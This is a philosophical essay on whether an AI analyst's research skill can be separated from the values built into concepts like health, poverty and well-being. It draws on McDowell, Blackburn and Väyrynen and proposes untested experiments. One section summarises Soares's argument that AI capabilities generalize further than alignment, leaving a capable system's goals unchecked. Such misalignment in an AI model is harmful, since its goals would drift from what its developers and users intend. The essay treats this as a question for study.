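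> If being poor means living on less than $3.00 a day, the number of poor people fell from about 2.3 billion in 1990 to about 811 million in 2026. If it means living on less than $8.30 a day, the number hardly changed, at about 3.7 billion, although the poor became a smaller share of the world's population. The 2026 figures are projections from earlier data. The request did not define poverty, and the AI agent that wrote this report put the $3.00 line first. It did so in 19 of 20 runs, but when the $8.30 figures came first in the file, it put those first in 14 of 20, so readers should not take the order as a judgment about which line matters more. Both results assume that poverty is a lack of money, that one fixed standard suits every country, and that everyone below the line counts equally, however poor. People who think poverty means falling behind one's own society, or going without schooling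 and clean water, have reason to reject these assumptions. That disagreement is partly about values, and more data would not settle it. The agent did not test those definitions because the file contained only counts at fixed lines. The World Bank based the $3.00 line on the median of 23 poor countries' national poverty lines. The agent consulted nobody about whether to use it. The code and a log of all the agent's analyses, including those it left out, accompany the report.

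## Whether research skill in these fields can be separated from values

Disclosure statements may still be necessary as AI improves. A well-known argument about AI gives a reason to doubt that a more capable agent would also know better what health or poverty is.

### Capabilities and alignment

In *A central AI alignment problem*, Nate Soares claims that the capabilities of AI systems generalize further than their alignment. An aligned system has the goals its developers intended, and a trait generalizes if it carries over to situations unlike those in training. Soares reasons that many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, just as the same arithmetic applies to apples and pebbles, so systems that start out different converge on the same skills as they improve. But a system with those skills could have almost any goal (he calls the goal a "free parameter"),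 and no comparable process moves its goal towards what people want.

His analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured apes that left descendants, and a taste for food and sex helped them do so. When humans became clever enough to understand this, they still ate for pleasure rather than for the sake of their descendants, and they invented condoms. Clever people want more accurate beliefs, but few want to stop enjoying food.

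*“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* dates the post to 2022 and connects it with Eliezer Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin" from the same year. The argument is that reality corrects false beliefs but not values. A bridge's collapse shows an engineer that she was wrong to believe it would hold, but nothing that happens to the bridge shows a saboteur that he is wrong to want it to collapse.

Soares also predicts that AI will at some point improve suddenly in areas far from its training, and that its alignment will then fail. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* disputes this, arguing that evolution produced such a leap for reasons specific to evolution. Beren Millidge also disagrees, arguing that alignment probably generalizes further than capabilities. But the point about correction doesn't depend on a sudden leap, and it applies directly to mixed claims.

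### What observation can correct

Suppose an AI analyst uses an online survey to estimate a town's average life satisfaction at 7.4 out of 10. Interviewers then go door to door and get an average of 7.0. The analyst finds that the online survey missed the fifth of residents who rarely use the internet, whose average rating is 5.4. Since 0.8 × 7.4 + 0.2 × 5.4 = 7.0, this explains the error, and the analyst can avoid it next time.

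The analyst also reports the 7.0 as the town's well-being. As with the German diaries, more interviews alone can't correct that choice of definition, because a hedonist could accept every answer and still deny that life satisfaction is well-being.

Facts can still bear on the choice of definition, but only together with another value judgment. If people rated their lives half a point higher on sunny days, that would be a reason to doubt that the ratings capture how well their lives are going, but only for someone who already thinks that a sunny afternoon makes little difference to how well a life goes.

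Alexandrova quotes Anderson's reply that evidence supports scientific theories without logically entailing them. Facts might support value judgments in the same way. The comparison is sound but limited, because a survey can contradict what a theory about life satisfaction predicts, whereas the claim that well-being is life satisfaction predicts nothing by itself. Philosophers influenced by John Dewey would answer that people test values by living according to them. Someone who arranges her life around pleasant feelings and comes to regret it has learned something about well-being. An AI analyst doesn't have to live by the definitions it uses, but it can read about people who have.

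Training corrects a language model's use of thick concepts mostly by comparing it with existing text. If most articles call life-satisfaction scores "well-being", the model will be trained to predict that usage, whether or not it is a good one. Soares similarly warns that a model's ability to answer moral questions as well as other questions is little evidence about its alignment.

### The separable view

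On the separable view, research skill is the ability to make good estimates under any given definition, and values matter only for choosing the definition. An analyst chooses how to operationalize a concept, then works out what the data show if one accepts that choice. Somebody with different values could make the choice for her without making her any worse at working out what the data show under it.

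On Lewens's reading, a claim can be mixed in Alexandrova's sense without having any evaluative content, as long as people had evaluative reasons for defining its terms as they did. His examples include COVID-19 deaths and BMI. Experts at the World Health Organization wanted BMI cut-offs to pick out people with "a high risk of an undesirable health state", but checking whether somebody's BMI is over 30 takes only arithmetic. Lewens contrasts this with Matthew Brown's view that description and evaluation can't be separated in concepts like poverty and well-being.

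Some philosophers think that everyday thick words can also be separated into description and evaluation. *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument* (Blomberg 2007) describes an analysis that R. M. Hare and others defended. On this analysis, to call something kind is to say that it has certain descriptive qualities and that one approves of it because of them. An analyst could then learn the qualities and leave out the approval. If "healthy" works like this, an agent could apply it neutrally even without a written formula.

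### McDowell's argument

The philosopher John McDowell argued in 1981 that this division isn't always possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out his reasoning roughly as follows:

1. If an evaluative concept could be divided into a description and an evaluation, someone could learn exactly what people apply it to without understanding the evaluation.
2. Nobody can reliably anticipate how people will apply such a concept to new cases without understanding the evaluation.
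3. So the concept can't be divided in this way.

McDowell doubts that an outsider who watched a community use a word for some virtue, without trying to understand what its members admire, could always predict which new actions they would call by that word. Margaret Little's example shows why. Kicking a dog, teasing a sensitive person and forgetting to invite someone to a party can all be cruel, but causing the pain of a spinal tap isn't, and it is hard to say what the cruel acts share except that they are cruel.

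"Healthy" can also be hard to apply to new cases without understanding the values behind it. A doctor may call the loss of ten kilos healthy in a man with a fatty liver and alarming in a woman with anorexia. An outsider could memorise both verdicts. But to judge whether the same loss was healthy in a dancer before an audition, the outsider would probably need to know why doctors care about weight.

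According to the entangled view, part of the skill of applying a thick concept is understanding its evaluative point. The view doesn't require anyone to share the evaluation. Bernard Williams thought that an observer could anticipate how people use a concept without having their values, if she grasped its point imaginatively. An AI analyst would therefore need to understand why people value health, but it wouldn't need to value health too. Blomberg complains that nobody has explained clearly how grasping a concept's point imaginatively differs from accepting it.

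Hare thought that someone who doesn't value kindness could easily predict whom others will call kind, because new cases resemble old ones. Blomberg objects that this assumes what McDowell denies, that the cases share a descriptive pattern. Simon Blackburn accepts that for some concepts, such as "funny", there may be no such pattern for the outsider to find. But he denies that this undermines McDowell's target, non-cognitivism, which is the view that evaluations mainly express attitudes rather than beliefs. People can use an evaluative word consistently without one description that fits everything they apply it to, as long as they can point to some difference when they react differently to two cases. The doctor can do this by mentioning the liver and the anorexia, without a formula for all healthy weight loss.

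Blackburn also thinks that most thick words have a recognisable descriptive range. For example, people call someone courageous for facing dangers that would daunt others. "Healthy" is probably more like "courageous" than "funny", since it mostly concerns how bodies and minds function. If so, an outsider could get many cases right and would be unsure mainly about the difficult ones.

Pekka Väyrynen argues in *Shapelessness in Context* that the outsider's difficulty isn't specific to concepts that involve values. If an outsider can't apply "cruel" to new cases without understanding cruelty, the reason may be that concepts in general are hard to reduce to other concepts. "Horse" and "red" are notoriously hard to define without using the concept itself, and the same seems true of "painful" and of some biologists' terms for parts of the body. This reply seems right. Even if an AI agent needs the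 concept of health to classify patients, it doesn't follow that it needs values, just as it doesn't need values to recognise horses.

But dividing a concept into parts doesn't guarantee that anyone can apply it neutrally. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka suggest that to call a distribution "just" is to say that it is good and that it has certain unspecified features that make any distribution that has them good. This analysis separates the description from the evaluation, but nobody can tell which distributions are just without a view about which features make them good. If "healthy" means having whatever features of body and mind make someone's condition good, an analyst has to adopt or borrow a view about what those features are.

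How far research skill can be separated from values depends largely on how precise the definitions are. Under the new obesity criteria, a BMI above 40 is enough to establish that someone has excess fat, and any program can check this. But the criteria also include whether fat has made daily activities substantially harder. If an agent reads in a patient's notes that he now takes the lift instead of the stairs, it has to decide whether this counts, and it will probably decide better if it understands why being able to move around matters to people. Skill and values are therefore easier to separate in calculating a prevalence rate than in classifying the notes.

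### How facts improve judgments of value

Alexandrova's point that scientists learn about values from facts also supports the entangled view, because on her account researchers' value judgments help them detect those facts. A psychologist who measured only growth and nutrition could have concluded that well-fed orphans in an institution were doing fine. She had to think that a child's ties to other people might matter too before she could notice that the orphans were doing badly.

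A defender of the separable view can reply that the orphans' withdrawal is a fact, and that judging it to be bad for them is a separate step. That is true, but in practice finding the facts and judging them depend on each other. There are endless facts about any child, and a researcher with no idea what is good for children wouldn't know which to record. Being skilled at estimating under a given definition would not help her notice that the definition had left something out.

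### What the two views predict for an AI analyst

Suppose developers train an AI analyst on the health literature. If research skill can be separated from values, the analyst should work equally well with any definition of health a user supplies. If it can't, the analyst will have learned a conception of health along with the skill. The predictions in the table are untested.

| Test | If skill is separable | If skill is entangled |
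|---|---|---|
| Supply a precise but unfamiliar definition of health | As accurate as with a familiar definition of equal difficulty | Drifts back to the usual conception in hard cases |
| Train the analyst only to estimate more accurately | Its default definition stays the same | Its default definition may change too |
| Show it how a community applies a concept, but not why | Predicts new cases as well as it would with the reasons | Predicts new cases worse |

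For the first test, researchers could define health as being able to do everything one has chosen to do. By this definition, a woman who uses a wheelchair and does all she wants is fully healthy, while a runner too exhausted to train is not. If the agent kept rating the woman as less than fully healthy, it would be applying some other conception of health. But it might only be making the kind of mistake people make when someone redefines a familiar word. Väyrynen's argument suggests a control: redefine an equally familiar neutral word, such as "vehicle", and count the mistakes again. There would be evidence that values played a part only if the agent made more mistakes with "health".

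The third test is harder to run, because a language model is trained on a great deal of text about why people care about health, and leaving the reasons out of a prompt doesn't remove them from the model. Researchers would need to invent a concept and an imaginary community that uses it. Even if a model then predicted new cases well, that would not refute McDowell, because the model might have inferred the concept's point from the examples. According to Blomberg, Jonathan Dancy argued in 1998 that the neural networks of the time already showed that a concept with no descriptive pattern could in principle be learned.

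The researchers could therefore add that the community has stopped caring about something behind the concept, such as physical strength, and ask how its members will now use the word. An agent that understands the point of the concept should change its predictions in the right cases, but one that has only learned a pattern from the old examples has no basis for doing so.

Soares's argument also suggests that as models improve with each generation, their estimates under a fixed definition should get closer to the truth, and so to one another. There is no similar reason to expect the definitions they use by default to get closer to the right ones. If those definitions did become more alike, the most likely explanation would be that the models had learned from much the same literature.

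### Imitation, endorsement and error

An AI analyst can learn a field's conception of health without endorsing it, just as an atheist historian can tell which remarks a medieval court would have called blasphemous. A language model can continue either a public-health report that counts deafness as a loss of health or an essay by a deaf author who denies that deafness is a loss, and do so equally well. This skill shows that it knows how each author uses these terms, but not that it accepts either view. Whether the analyst endorses the field's conception makes little difference to readers of its report, since the finding is a mixed claim either way.

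Shared usage of a term also doesn't show that the values behind it are right. Väyrynen points out that people who use a term competently can still be wrong about what it applies to. They can also apply it just as their community does when the community's values are bad, which is why many people who know what "lewd" covers refuse to use the word.

A model trained only on American psychiatry textbooks from the 1960s would have classified homosexuality as a disorder and agreed almost perfectly with the experts of the time. But in 1957 the psychologist Evelyn Hooker had already published a comparison of 30 gay men with 30 heterosexual men. Experts who read the men's psychological test results without knowing which men were gay could not tell the two groups apart and rated them equally well adjusted.

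Hooker's results were good evidence against the common belief that gay men were generally maladjusted, and they gave psychiatrists a reason to reconsider the diagnosis. But someone who judged health by contribution to reproduction, as Boorse partly does, could have accepted all her data and still called homosexuality a disorder. A model trained on the old textbooks could likewise have corrected its estimate of how well adjusted gay men were without changing its definition of a disorder.
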